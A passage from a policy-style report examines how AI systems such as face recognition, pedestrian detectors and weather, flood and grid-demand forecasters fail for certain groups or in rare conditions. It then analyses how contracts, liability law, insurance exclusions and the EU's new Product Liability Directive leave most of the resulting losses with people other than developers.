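The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues that modern face recognition is highly accurate, that the weak algorithms included in tests are less likely to reach the market, and that image quality causes most errors. This is partly true, since algorithms have improved a great deal. But a customer can keep an old version in service for years after its developer has released better ones, as happened with the UK police database.

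NIST's latest results by demographic group also show large differences between current algorithms. NIST used about 858,000 good-quality photographs, like those on visa applications, to search a database of about 728,000 border-crossing photographs. For each algorithm, it set the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who were not in the database returned a false match. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times higher. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

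The raw rates partly reflect how many people from each group were in the database. It held about 28,000 Eastern European women but only 10,700 West African women, which gave searches for West African women fewer chances of a false match. After adjusting for this, NIST estimated that one algorithm was about four times as likely to falsely match two West African women as two Eastern European women, and another was about 60 times as likely. A buyer can therefore reduce the inequality considerably by choosing an algorithm with a smaller disparity.

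High overall accuracy does not show which product is fairer. CaraComp cites research covered by the Federation of American Scientists on the top-performing system as of March 2025. For every false match the system made among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, it made 358 among West African women over 65. Both rates may be small, but in a search of millions of photographs even a small rate produces many false matches.

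False matches can be much rarer in the field. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that live cameras run by London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match. The trial cost £320,000 and led directly to no arrests. One false match is too few to show whether the system treats groups equally, and live cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, which is usually far shorter than a national custody database.

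NIST's group results do not cover the worst images that police use. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, describes a "capture envelope" of conditions in which the technology works, including a sharp, well-lit face turned no more than about five degrees to the side. In the NPL's test, the volunteers' eyes were about 200 pixels apart and every face was in focus. By contrast, Grother shows an image of only 32 by 24 pixels that scored highly against a photograph of a different person, so poor images can produce false matches as well as misses. The UK inspectors found officers submitting images that were blurred or contained several faces, and Futurescot's *Poor quality custody images risks facial recognition technology in Scotland* reports similar concerns about the photographs in the database itself.

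The NIST and NPL tests used good images, so poor image quality doesn't explain the gaps they found. NIST attributes unequal false matches to training data that lack diversity and to developers who don't train their algorithms to equalise the rates. Whether blur widens or narrows the gap depends on the algorithm, and NIST acknowledges that nobody has fully measured the effect. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that missed matches, by contrast, can result from underexposed photographs of dark skin and from cameras set at the wrong height for very tall or short people. It is reasonable to infer that some groups were under-represented in the training data for Cognitec's algorithm, but the NPL tested only the algorithm's results.

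### From a shop's video to a settlement

Robert Williams's case shows how a poor image and weak checks can lead to a wrongful arrest. In 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole watches from a shop in Detroit. Michigan State Police ran a grainy still from the shop's surveillance video through face recognition software, which returned an old driving licence photograph of Williams. According to the ACLU, which represented him, a detective then put it in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft. She chose Williams, and in January 2020 police arrested him in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours.

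The line-up did not independently confirm the software's match, because the software had picked Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video, and anyone comparing the same video with six photographs was likely to pick him too. The thief's face was also hard to see. Williams is Black, and the algorithm may have been more prone to false matches for Black men, but a single case can't show whether this contributed.

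Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 for $300,000. It also agreed not to arrest anyone or hold a line-up based only on a face search result. The software's supplier was not a defendant. Williams was arrested and then waited more than four years for compensation, which the city's taxpayers paid.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the US up to March 2026. The true number may be higher, because suspects don't always learn that police used the software. Police held one of the nine, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. An officer who compared her with the video should have caught the software's mistake. CaraComp also reported on a grandmother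 who spent six months in jail after a wrong match.

By November 2025, British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. But according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*, Thames Valley Police has conceded that its arrest of a man named Choudhury "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The force denied racial profiling, saying that officers had assessed the images themselves before the arrest. If an officer checks every match, the developer can use the same reasoning to blame the officer for any arrest that follows.

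Officers are a weak safeguard because comparing unfamiliar faces is hard. Grother cites a 2015 experiment by White and colleagues in which people looked for a target among eight candidates that software had selected. Students made errors about half the time, and passport officers who used such software at work did no better. Trained specialists were about 20 percentage points more accurate. Grother adds that people do worse when they are tired, rushed or looking at faces from an unfamiliar group, so human review may repeat some of the software's errors.

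Private companies that use face recognition can also harm bystanders. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used it to look for shoplifters, and false matches led staff to confront innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl whom they searched. False matches were more common in shops serving mainly Black and Asian communities. The Federal Trade Commission banned Rite Aid from using the technology in its shops for five years, so the penalty fell on the deployer, as it did in Detroit.

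### Pedestrians in research tests

A pedestrian detector only has to recognise that a person is present, so the dangerous error is missing someone. Researchers test detectors on street images in which people have marked every pedestrian, then compare the share of each group that the detectors miss.

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, first released in 2023, Li, Chen and colleagues compared how often eight research detectors missed pedestrians of different ages, genders and skin tones. They labelled 8,311 street images, recording age for 20,115 pedestrians, gender for 16,070 and skin tone for 3,513. The miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. Differences between men and women became significant at night. An early version of the paper also reported a gap of about 7.5 points between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned pedestrians, but the final version emphasizes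 age. Skin tone is hard to judge in a distant or badly lit figure, which may be why the researchers labelled it for so few people.

Children may be rare in the training images, but their small size also makes them harder to detect. A child fills fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance, and a parked car can more easily hide a child. More training images of children might therefore narrow the detection gap between children and adults without closing it, and a better camera might help as much as better data.

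In the best-known study on skin tone, *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern found that detectors were on average about 5 percentage points less accurate for people with darker skin. Neither the time of day nor obstructions explained the gap. This makes it more plausible that darker-skinned people were under-represented in the training data or that training had another fault, though it doesn't prove either.

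### Vehicles on the road

These results can't be read directly as collision rates. Research detectors usually examine one image at a time, whereas a car receives many images a second and may also have radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A car that misses a child in one image may detect the child a moment later, in time to brake.

Tests of whole vehicles support the concerns about children and darkness. In 2019, the American Automobile Association tested automatic braking in four cars at 20 miles per hour in daylight. The cars hit an adult dummy crossing the road 60% of the time and a child dummy running out from between parked cars 89% of the time. The two situations differed, so the figures don't isolate the effect of age. The systems were ineffective at night.

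Crash records are better evidence of what happens to real people. In 2022, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported that cars with pedestrian braking had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than similar cars without it, but found no difference on unlit roads at night, so the technology does little for people who walk there. In a 2025 test by the same institute, two of three cars mostly failed to slow for a dummy wearing the kind of reflective strips that make roadworkers easier for drivers to see. The strips seem to have interfered with the cars' sensors. None of these vehicle tests compared skin tones, so there is no good evidence on whether the skin-tone gap in research detectors leads to more injuries.

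In 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected her more than five seconds before the impact but classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had both built the system and put it on the road, so it could not leave the compensation to a customer, and it reached a confidential settlement with her family. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

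## Weather, flood and power forecasting in unfamiliar conditions

Forecasters often cannot collect more data on the conditions their models handle badly, whereas a developer whose pedestrian detector misses children can collect more pictures of children. The most damaging events are rare, and some are stronger than anything in the decades for which good records exist. Data are also scarcest where there are the fewest weather stations and river gauges, and nobody can go back to measure the storms that went unrecorded there.

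Weather is the best-studied case. A conventional forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and uses the equations of physics to calculate what comes next. An AI weather model starts from the same kind of estimate but uses patterns learned from past weather instead. It usually predicts six or twelve hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next one. Most such models are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They run at least 10,000 times faster than physics-based models and are often more accurate on average, but most of the weather in that average is ordinary.

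### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a model can forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. They took the 1979 to 2015 training data for FourCastNet, an AI weather model, and deleted every sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the top three classes. The deleted samples made up a quarter of the data. The researchers trained one version of the model on the remaining data and, to control for the smaller dataset, another with a quarter of the samples removed at random and all the strong storms left in. They tested both, and a third version trained on all the data, on 20 Category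 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

The two versions that had strong storms in their training data forecast new ones fairly well, though a little too weak, but the third, trained without them, did not. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. Almost all the forecasts from the first two versions reached Category 5 strength, but every forecast from the third began with the storm weakening, and none brought the pressure below 980 hectopascals in five days. People in the storm's path would have prepared for a Category 3 hurricane, and nothing in the forecast would have warned them that it was wrong. Yet the third version was about as good as the others at forecasting ordinary weather, and even the paths of strong storms, so a weather agency that checked only those things would have missed the problem.

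Two other versions were trained without strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the Western Pacific. Both correctly forecast that storms in that basin would intensify, and many of the forecast storms reached Category 5. They were usually less accurate than the version trained on all the data, although the one without strong Pacific storms matched it on 3 of 13 Pacific cyclones. The model could therefore apply what it had learned in one ocean to another, but it could not apply what it had learned from deep winter storms in the middle latitudes to tropical cyclones, even though those winter storms stayed in the training data throughout. Their pressures are just as low, but they are driven by temperature contrasts, while tropical cyclones get their energy from condensing moisture.

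A real storm provided a similar test in April 2024, when 60 millimetres of rain fell in 12 hours on the area around Dubai. The maximum for that area in the training data was 33. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), two of three AI models forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead, while the third stayed below the old maximum. The training data included many storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more. The researchers concluded that the models had probably learned from those storms, and found no evidence that they had learned from weaker ones. This conclusion is less certain than the cyclone result because the models were not retrained without the storms from elsewhere. Together, the two studies suggest that an event new to one region may be predictable if something similar has happened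 elsewhere, but that an event new to the whole world may not be.

### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind at some location broke its 1979–2017 record for that calendar month. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, counting each location and time separately. Most of the AI models were more accurate than ECMWF's high-resolution physics model over the whole year, but the physics model was more accurate on the records at almost every forecast range. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the old maximum. The AI models also tended to go wrong on the same events, so checking one against another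 would have protected a forecaster less than expected.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, dispute the conclusion. The AI models in that comparison each produce a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error, so their best forecast is the average of all possible outcomes. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 34°C or 40°C and the record is 38°C, the best forecast is 37°C, and the model predicts no record despite a 50% chance of one. A single run of a physics model instead produces one possible outcome, which is sometimes a record.

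Wessel and colleagues tested two recent Google models against ECMWF's physics-based model on forecasts of heat over land in 2022. They compared sets of about 50 forecasts, which show a range of possible outcomes.

| Forecasts | Records hotter than every forecast in the set | Improvement over the physics set in predicting whether a record occurs, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 39–45% | – |
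| Physics with a statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 24% |

This is good evidence that current AI models need not be worse than physics-based models at forecasting record heat. It is weaker evidence that they can extrapolate, which Wessel and colleagues don't claim, because a local heat record may resemble hot days elsewhere in the training data, just as Dubai's storm resembled storms elsewhere. The study also covers only one year and one variable, and its results depend on which temperature data the forecasts are checked against. The AI sets missed 50% to 52% of records entirely when checked against 5,778 weather stations, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics set. However, the physics set was better at predicting records at some times of day when both were checked against ERA5.

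AI forecasts of tropical cyclones have also improved, but errors remain. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that WeatherNext 2 forecast storm locations better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms from 2025. However, it underestimated the strongest winds, which the ensemble forecast more accurately. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, an earlier AI model, forecast typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns.

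Better data seem to have fixed much of the problem with wind strength. ERA5 is too coarse to show a cyclone's peak winds, so a model trained only on it makes storms too weak. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google model trained on global weather data and expert records of nearly 5,000 cyclones. Its forecasts of a storm's position five days ahead were off by 230 kilometres on average, compared with 370 for ECMWF's set of physics-based forecasts. Up to about three days ahead, its forecasts of wind strength were also significantly better than those of the specialised US hurricane model.

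Training data cannot include real examples of storms stronger than any on record, so Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, propose making artificial ones. They slightly changed the starting conditions for Hurricane Fiona of 2022 and produced a storm that turned west towards the US coast, as Sandy did in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. A forecasting model could be trained on such storms, but it would inherit any mistakes in the model that made them.

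### Rich and poor countries

Weather forecasts were less accurate in poorer countries long before AI. *Global inequalities in weather forecasts* (Linsenmeier and Shrader, 2023) found that people in rich countries typically get a better temperature forecast for a week ahead than people in poor countries get for the next day. Poorer countries have fewer weather stations, their stations report less often, and they launch fewer weather balloons. AI models depend on the same observations for training and for the starting point of each forecast. *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which ECMWF's AI model improved on its physics model most in wealthier and more densely populated regions.

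The gap doesn't always run in that direction. *SAFE* (Masi and Balestriero, 2025) compared the errors of six AI models by country, region and income. Four of the six were least accurate in low-income countries at twelve hours ahead, but all six were least accurate in high-income countries from two days ahead. This probably has more to do with latitude than with wealth. Many rich countries lie in the middle latitudes, where temperature and pressure change more from day to day than in the tropics, so an equally skilful forecast has a larger error in degrees. The study also measured errors against ERA5, which relies more heavily on a physics model where instruments are scarce. A small error in those places may mean only that the AI model has learned to match the physics model.

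Rainfall in Africa shows both the benefit of AI models and this difficulty of measurement. Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026), in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, found that AI models improved on ECMWF's physics forecasts by a median of about 5%. The gain was 7% to 10% in parts of eastern and southern Africa but only 3% to 5% in the Congo Basin, where observations are sparse, and the physics model did better in dry highlands. Measured against one of the study's three reference rainfall datasets, nearly every model did worse over the continent as a whole than a forecast based on the long-term average. Nath and colleagues suspect a flaw in that dataset, but the shortage of rain gauges makes this hard to confirm. A country can now run a good forecasting model without a supercomputer, but it still needs rain gauges to check the forecasts.

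Satellites can partly replace ground instruments. *An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* (2025) describes a Google model that predicts rain over the next few hours without needing radar. Its forecasts for the tropics and the Global South were usually at least as accurate as those of ECMWF's physics model for the Global North.

None of these studies measures who was hurt or lost money because of the differences in accuracy. Masi and Balestriero cite research finding that more accurate forecasts of extreme heat reduce deaths, so a persistent gap could plausibly lead to more deaths. But Mozaffari and colleagues find almost no rigorous evidence that AI warning systems improve health or other outcomes, partly because a warning does little for people without sturdy shelter. Dubai's storm caused about $3 billion in insured losses and five reported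 deaths even though ECMWF's physics model had forecast it accurately, so the size of a disaster is a poor guide to the quality of the forecast.

### Rivers without gauges

Flood forecasting provides the best evidence that AI can help places with little data. Hydrologists traditionally adjust a model to each river using years of measurements from a gauge, which records the water level or flow. But many rivers, especially in poorer countries, have no gauge. As recently as 2021, Google designed its flood warning system for large rivers with gauges, and *Flood forecasting with machine learning models in an operational framework* (2021) described reliable prediction elsewhere as an unsolved problem.

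The solution was to train one model on many rivers. It learns how different kinds of catchment respond to rain and snow, then applies this to rivers whose flow nobody has measured. *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (2023) reports that forecasts of extreme floods on these ungauged rivers, up to five days ahead, were about as reliable as same-day estimates from the leading global physics-based system. *AIFL* (2026), which presents a newer global model, also reports that this approach predicts ungauged rivers accurately and outperforms physics-based models tuned to a region. As with cyclones in different oceans, the model can make up for missing local data because similar cases exist elsewhere.

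Researchers test flood forecasts for ungauged rivers by withholding the data from a gauged one, because they can't check a forecast where there are no measurements. If rivers without gauges tend to be smaller, drier or more heavily altered by people, the published accuracy may be too optimistic for them. River models also need rainfall as an input, so weak rain forecasts in places such as the Congo Basin make flood forecasts there less reliable. *Fine Flood Forecasts* (2025) proposes adjusting a global model with local data, but that requires a gauge and someone to do the work, most likely a national agency.

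Even so, many communities would otherwise have a poor forecast or none. A flood model that is less accurate in Malawi than in Germany could still do more good in Malawi. If a rule made the developer pay for every missed flood, the developer might withdraw the model from Malawi first.

### Electricity demand in a sudden freeze

Supply and demand on an electricity grid must balance from moment to moment. Each day, the grid operator forecasts the next day's demand from the expected weather, the day of the week and recent use. It then decides how much spare capacity to hold and which power stations should be ready, since some take many hours to start and may need to buy gas in advance. If the forecast is too high, customers pay for power stations that stand idle. If it is too low, the operator uses its reserves, buys from neighbours and asks people to use less. As a last resort, it imposes rolling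 blackouts, cutting off one area after another.

Winter Storm Elliott struck the eastern United States just before Christmas 2022, combining unusual weather with a holiday weekend. In the region served by PJM, the largest US grid operator, temperatures fell by 29°F (16°C) in 12 hours on 23 December, the sharpest drop in a decade, according to Energy Connects' *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm*. A presentation by Sotkiewicz on PJM's performance shows that its forecast early that morning underestimated demand for 8 a.m. on 24 December by 8.6%, or about 11,000 megawatts. ScottMadden's *Winter Storm Elliott* gives an error of around 10% for Duke Energy Carolinas, a utility further south.

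Elliott is a documented failure of demand forecasting in unfamiliar conditions, but it is unclear from these figures whether the forecasting models were machine-learned, so it can't be counted as a documented AI failure. A model trained on past demand would be vulnerable to the same combination of cold and holiday, as would a formula an engineer had fitted to the same data.

Duke imposed rolling blackouts on about 500,000 customers in the Carolinas on 24 December. In Kentucky, two affiliated utilities, LG&E and KU, ordered them for the first time. PJM avoided them. The forecast error left utilities less prepared, but many gas-fired power stations also broke down or could not get fuel. The Kentucky Public Service Commission (2023) lists power station failures and the loss of imports and shared reserves from neighbours as causes of the Kentucky blackouts. The neighbours withheld that power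 because their own stations were failing while demand was rising. An inaccurate forecast in one state may therefore have contributed to blackouts in another, but no study estimates how many homes would have kept their power with accurate forecasts.

PJM's penalties applied to suppliers that had promised emergency power and failed to deliver it, but not to inaccurate demand forecasts. PJM first estimated that the penalties would total up to $2 billion. According to Utility Dive, the money went to suppliers that had delivered more than they owed, with nuclear plants receiving about a third of the generators' share. Households that had lost heat or had food spoil received none of it.

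Utilities can also pass higher fuel costs on to customers in later bills. Kentucky Power, another utility, asked to recover its fuel costs from the storm, but regulators refused, according to RTO Insider's *Winter Storm Elliott*, so the company bore the cost. The refusal doesn't show how much of that cost, if any, came from a bad forecast.

### Why the loss seldom reaches a developer

Suppose a forecasting error adds $20 million to the cost of running a grid that serves 10 million households. Each household pays an extra $2, which is far too little to justify a complaint and is included in the price of electricity. The developer may never hear of it. Flood and storm losses are larger for each victim, but most of the damage would usually have happened even with an accurate warning, so a victim seeking compensation would have to show what the warning would have allowed them to save.

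It is also hard to prove that a single forecast was wrong. If a model gives a 10% chance of a record and the record occurs, the model may have been right. Someone whose house has flooded has only one event to compare with the forecast, whereas Wessel and colleagues had nearly 800,000 local records. These occurred about 1.5 times as often as the forecasts implied, which showed that the physics set underestimated the chance of record heat.

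Few people receive an AI model's output directly. US hurricane forecasters combine several models and apply their own judgement, and since 2025 they have included WeatherNext Cyclones. Alet and colleagues found that adding it to the forecasters' standard blend reduced errors in a storm's track by 28% on average. Its mistakes tend to differ from those of the physics models, so blending protects the public. But if an official forecast were bad, the developer of each model could blame the other models or the forecaster who weighed them.

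The same uncertainty can arise with purchased software. Itron's software forecasts about 65% of peak demand across nine North American grid operators, according to S&P Global. After Elliott, the company's director of forecasting denied that the software was at fault in Texas. The company said the state's grid operator had not finished testing an improved version and had relied on other forecasts during the storm. It is prudent for an operator to test an update before relying on it, but the delay gives the supplier a reasonable defence if forecasts fail in the meantime.

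Often no company has sold the forecast. Google publishes its cyclone forecasts openly, so a government that relies on them may have no contract under which to claim. ECMWF, which is funded by its member governments, built its own AI model. If that model failed and a court managed to trace the loss to ECMWF, taxpayers would still pay, including some of the people who had been harmed. A national weather service that adapts a global model to its own territory also takes on part of the developer's role, usually with far less money and fewer observations than the organisation that built the original model.

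## How contracts, liability law and insurance divide the loss

A developer pays for a failure only if someone notices it, connects it to the developer and can recover the loss. Contracts, courts and insurers affect each of these steps, and a simple model shows how they combine.

### The developer's share

The total harm from a failure is the rate of harm per month, *r*, times the number of months until someone corrects it, *T*. The amount the developer can expect to pay is

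r · T · d · a · c

Here *d* is the chance that anyone detects the failure, *a* is the chance that a detected failure is attributed to the developer, and *c* is the fraction of the loss that victims can then recover from the developer. The *developer's share* is d · a · c.

Suppose a hospital triage system does $100,000 of harm a month for 10 months, or $1 million in total. If d = 0.5, a = 0.4 and c = 0.5, the developer's share is 10%. It can expect to pay $100,000, while patients, hospitals and their insurers bear the other $900,000.

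Suppose the developer could have prevented all of this harm by spending $300,000 on more varied training data. Society would have gained a net $700,000, but the developer would have spent $300,000 to save $100,000. If money were its only motive, it would reject any precaution that cost more than $100,000. It would also have little reason to fix the system quickly once it was in use, because each month of delay costs the developer $10,000 and everyone else $90,000.

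Because the three terms are multiplied together, improving only one has a limited effect. If detection were certain, the developer's share would rise only from 10% to 20%. If a contract reduced *c* to zero, the developer would pay no compensation, however much detection and proof improved.

The model leaves out repair costs, fines and lost sales, any of which can prompt a developer to act even if nobody sues. It also treats *T* as fixed, although early detection usually shortens it. The values are illustrative because the studies of sepsis alerts, speech recognition and face searches did not measure *d*, *a* or *c*.

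One response to a low share is to raise the damages. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 1998 that if wrongdoers sometimes escape liability, those who don't should pay damages equal to the harm divided by the chance of being held liable. In the example that chance is 20%, so the developer would pay $5 million for $1 million of harm. American courts can award punitive damages, but usually only for conduct much worse than carelessness. A small developer also might not have $5 million.

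### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to put the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take precautions that cost less than the accidents they would prevent.

The party that can prevent a harm most cheaply can change as more customers use a product. If one hospital uses a system, it could avoid the harm for $20,000 by testing the system on its own patients and resetting the cut-off, while the developer would need $300,000 of new data. If 50 hospitals use it, the local work would cost $1 million in total, but the developer would still spend only $300,000 because it needs to collect the data once. What each party knows also matters. The developer knows what is in the training data,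 the hospital knows who its patients are, and a patient or pedestrian usually knows neither.

Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) compared negligence, under which a company pays only if it was careless, with strict liability, under which it pays for the harm even if it was careful. Strict liability therefore also gives the company a reason to consider how widely to sell a risky product. But it can weaken the other party's reasons to take care. If a developer reimbursed every loss, a hospital could skip local testing and use a system designed for adults on children without paying for the resulting harm.

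This is a good objection to making developers pay for everything, but it doesn't justify a share of 10%. A court could make the developer pay for a gap in the training data and the hospital pay for its own carelessness, though separating the two would take time and expert evidence. The objection is also a weak reason to deny compensation to patients, who could hardly have prevented the error. It mainly concerns how the developer and the hospital should divide the cost once patients have been compensated.

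### Disclaimers, caps and indemnities

Software contracts mostly affect *c*, through three kinds of clause. In a disclaimer, the seller states that it makes no promise about how well the product works. For example, OpenAI released its Whisper speech model under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that supplies software "as is", without warranty of any kind, and excludes liability for any claim arising from its use.

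A liability cap limits what the seller pays, even when the seller is at fault. In its consumer terms of December 2024, OpenAI capped its total liability at $100 or the customer's previous 12 months of fees, whichever was greater. It also told users to check outputs for accuracy before using them, which would help it argue that a user who relied on an error was careless. Caps can also leave large customers with most of a loss. If a hospital pays $60,000 a year for software under a cap of one year's fees and loses $600,000, it can recover at most $60,000, even if it wins on every other point.

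An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. OpenAI's terms required business users to indemnify it against third-party claims arising from their use of its services. Under a clause like this, a developer that had to pay damages to a patient could then recover the money from the hospital. Ross Koppel and David Kreda described similar "hold harmless" clauses in contracts for electronic health records in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2009. The vendors reasoned that clinicians were responsible for catching errors, even those that came from the software.

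Indemnities can also protect customers. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over AI output. These promises don't cover a missed diagnosis or a wrong transcript, but they suggest that developers will take on a risk when enough customers insist. Companies also seem to prefer to leave the risk of financial errors with customers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes its clients bear the losses from an AI agent.

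Liability caps between businesses can reasonably be defended. A developer that charges $60,000 a year can't easily predict losses that depend on each buyer's patients and staff, and a cap lets it charge less and buy insurance. A large hospital group can negotiate the cap or accept the risk in return for a lower price. The argument is less convincing for a small hospital that must accept standard terms and can't afford to test the product. It doesn't apply to patients and bystanders, who never agreed to the contract and got no discount. A cap generally can't bind them, but they still have to prove their case.

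### Proving that the system caused the harm

Someone injured after a missed alert generally has to show that the system was defective and that the defect caused their injury. A claim can fail on causation even when the failure has clearly killed people.

Suppose that 100 patients receive late treatment because an alert failed. Thirty die, and 10 of them would have lived with prompt treatment, but nobody can tell which 10. The chance that the delay caused any particular death is therefore one in three. A court that requires causation to be more likely than not would reject all 30 claims. Some courts compensate patients for a lost chance of survival instead, but many do not.

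Other people's decisions make attribution even harder. A hospital can blame the alert, and the developer can reply that a nurse should have noticed the symptoms. After a wrongful arrest, the police and the software supplier can likewise blame each other. Even a strong claim may be too small to be worth bringing. Nobody would pay a machine learning expert $50,000 to recover a $2,000 loss, so many small losses have a *c* of zero in practice.

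### Insurers withdraw from AI risks

Insurance helps decide whether victims can collect what a court awards them, because a small developer may have few assets. It also protects hospitals and other deployers. According to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, most business policies until recently covered AI losses by default because they didn't mention AI, a situation lawyers call "silent AI". About twenty years ago, insurers similarly found that ordinary policies covered hacking losses nobody had priced, so they excluded those losses and sold separate cyber insurance.

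Insurers have begun to write exclusions for AI. In 2025 the US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies covering company directors and professional errors. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes the standard forms that most US general liability insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) includes a summary of each from Verisk, ISO's parent company.

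| Form | What it excludes when the loss arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

The last form matters most to developers because it concerns harm from things a company has sold. "Personal and advertising injury" includes false arrest and detention, so a similar exclusion for face recognition could leave a shop without cover if it detained the wrong customer.

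Insurers have good reason to be wary, because they depend on most customers not having losses at the same time, and one faulty model can fail everywhere it is used. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes an entire production run of faulty goods and leads to thousands of identical claims. Likewise, a medical model that fails older patients would fail them in every hospital that bought it. Insurers also have little loss history from which to set prices.

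Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed by April 2026 to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents. A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't show how many customers' policies contain it. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, expected the number to remain unclear until policies came up for renewal.

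Customers who lose this cover may struggle to replace it. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, found no replacement among "admitted" products, which state-licensed insurers sell under regulators' supervision. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most insurers' policies still don't mention AI. Insurer and customer may disagree after a loss about what such a policy covers. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

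The ISO wording leaves room for such disputes. It defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", including text, images and code. An AI scribe clearly fits this definition. Tools that predict sepsis or match faces are not generative AI in the usual sense, but an insurer could argue that a sepsis score or a face match is a "response".

An exclusion's effect on incentives depends on who loses the cover. A wealthy developer that must pay claims itself has more reason to prevent them. A start-up with $200,000 can pay only a fifth of a $1 million judgment, so it may behave as if the rest of the harm did not exist. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. If the hospital loses cover, more of the loss stays with the hospital or the patient. Insurers also lose the chance to reward careful developers, for example with lower premiums for a system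 that has passed external validation in several hospitals.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU has changed the law on all three terms, mainly attribution. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and makes manufacturers strictly liable when a defective product injures someone. The victim need not be a customer, so a pedestrian can claim as well as a driver.

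Software now counts as a product under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, include AI systems that run in the cloud and treat AI developers as manufacturers. Free and open-source software falls outside the law unless someone supplies it commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. Information isn't a product, so a flood forecast published on a website may fall outside the law even if a flood-warning program sold to a city is covered.

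A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product is meant to prevent harm, courts must consider whether it failed to do so. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm. A sepsis alert seems similar, although one missed case would not prove a defect. The text does not settle whether a system that is safe on average but unreliable for one group is defective. It mentions the needs of the intended users, which would not include those of a child in front of a car. A claimant could still argue that the public expects a pedestrian detector to detect children.

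#### Evidence and presumptions

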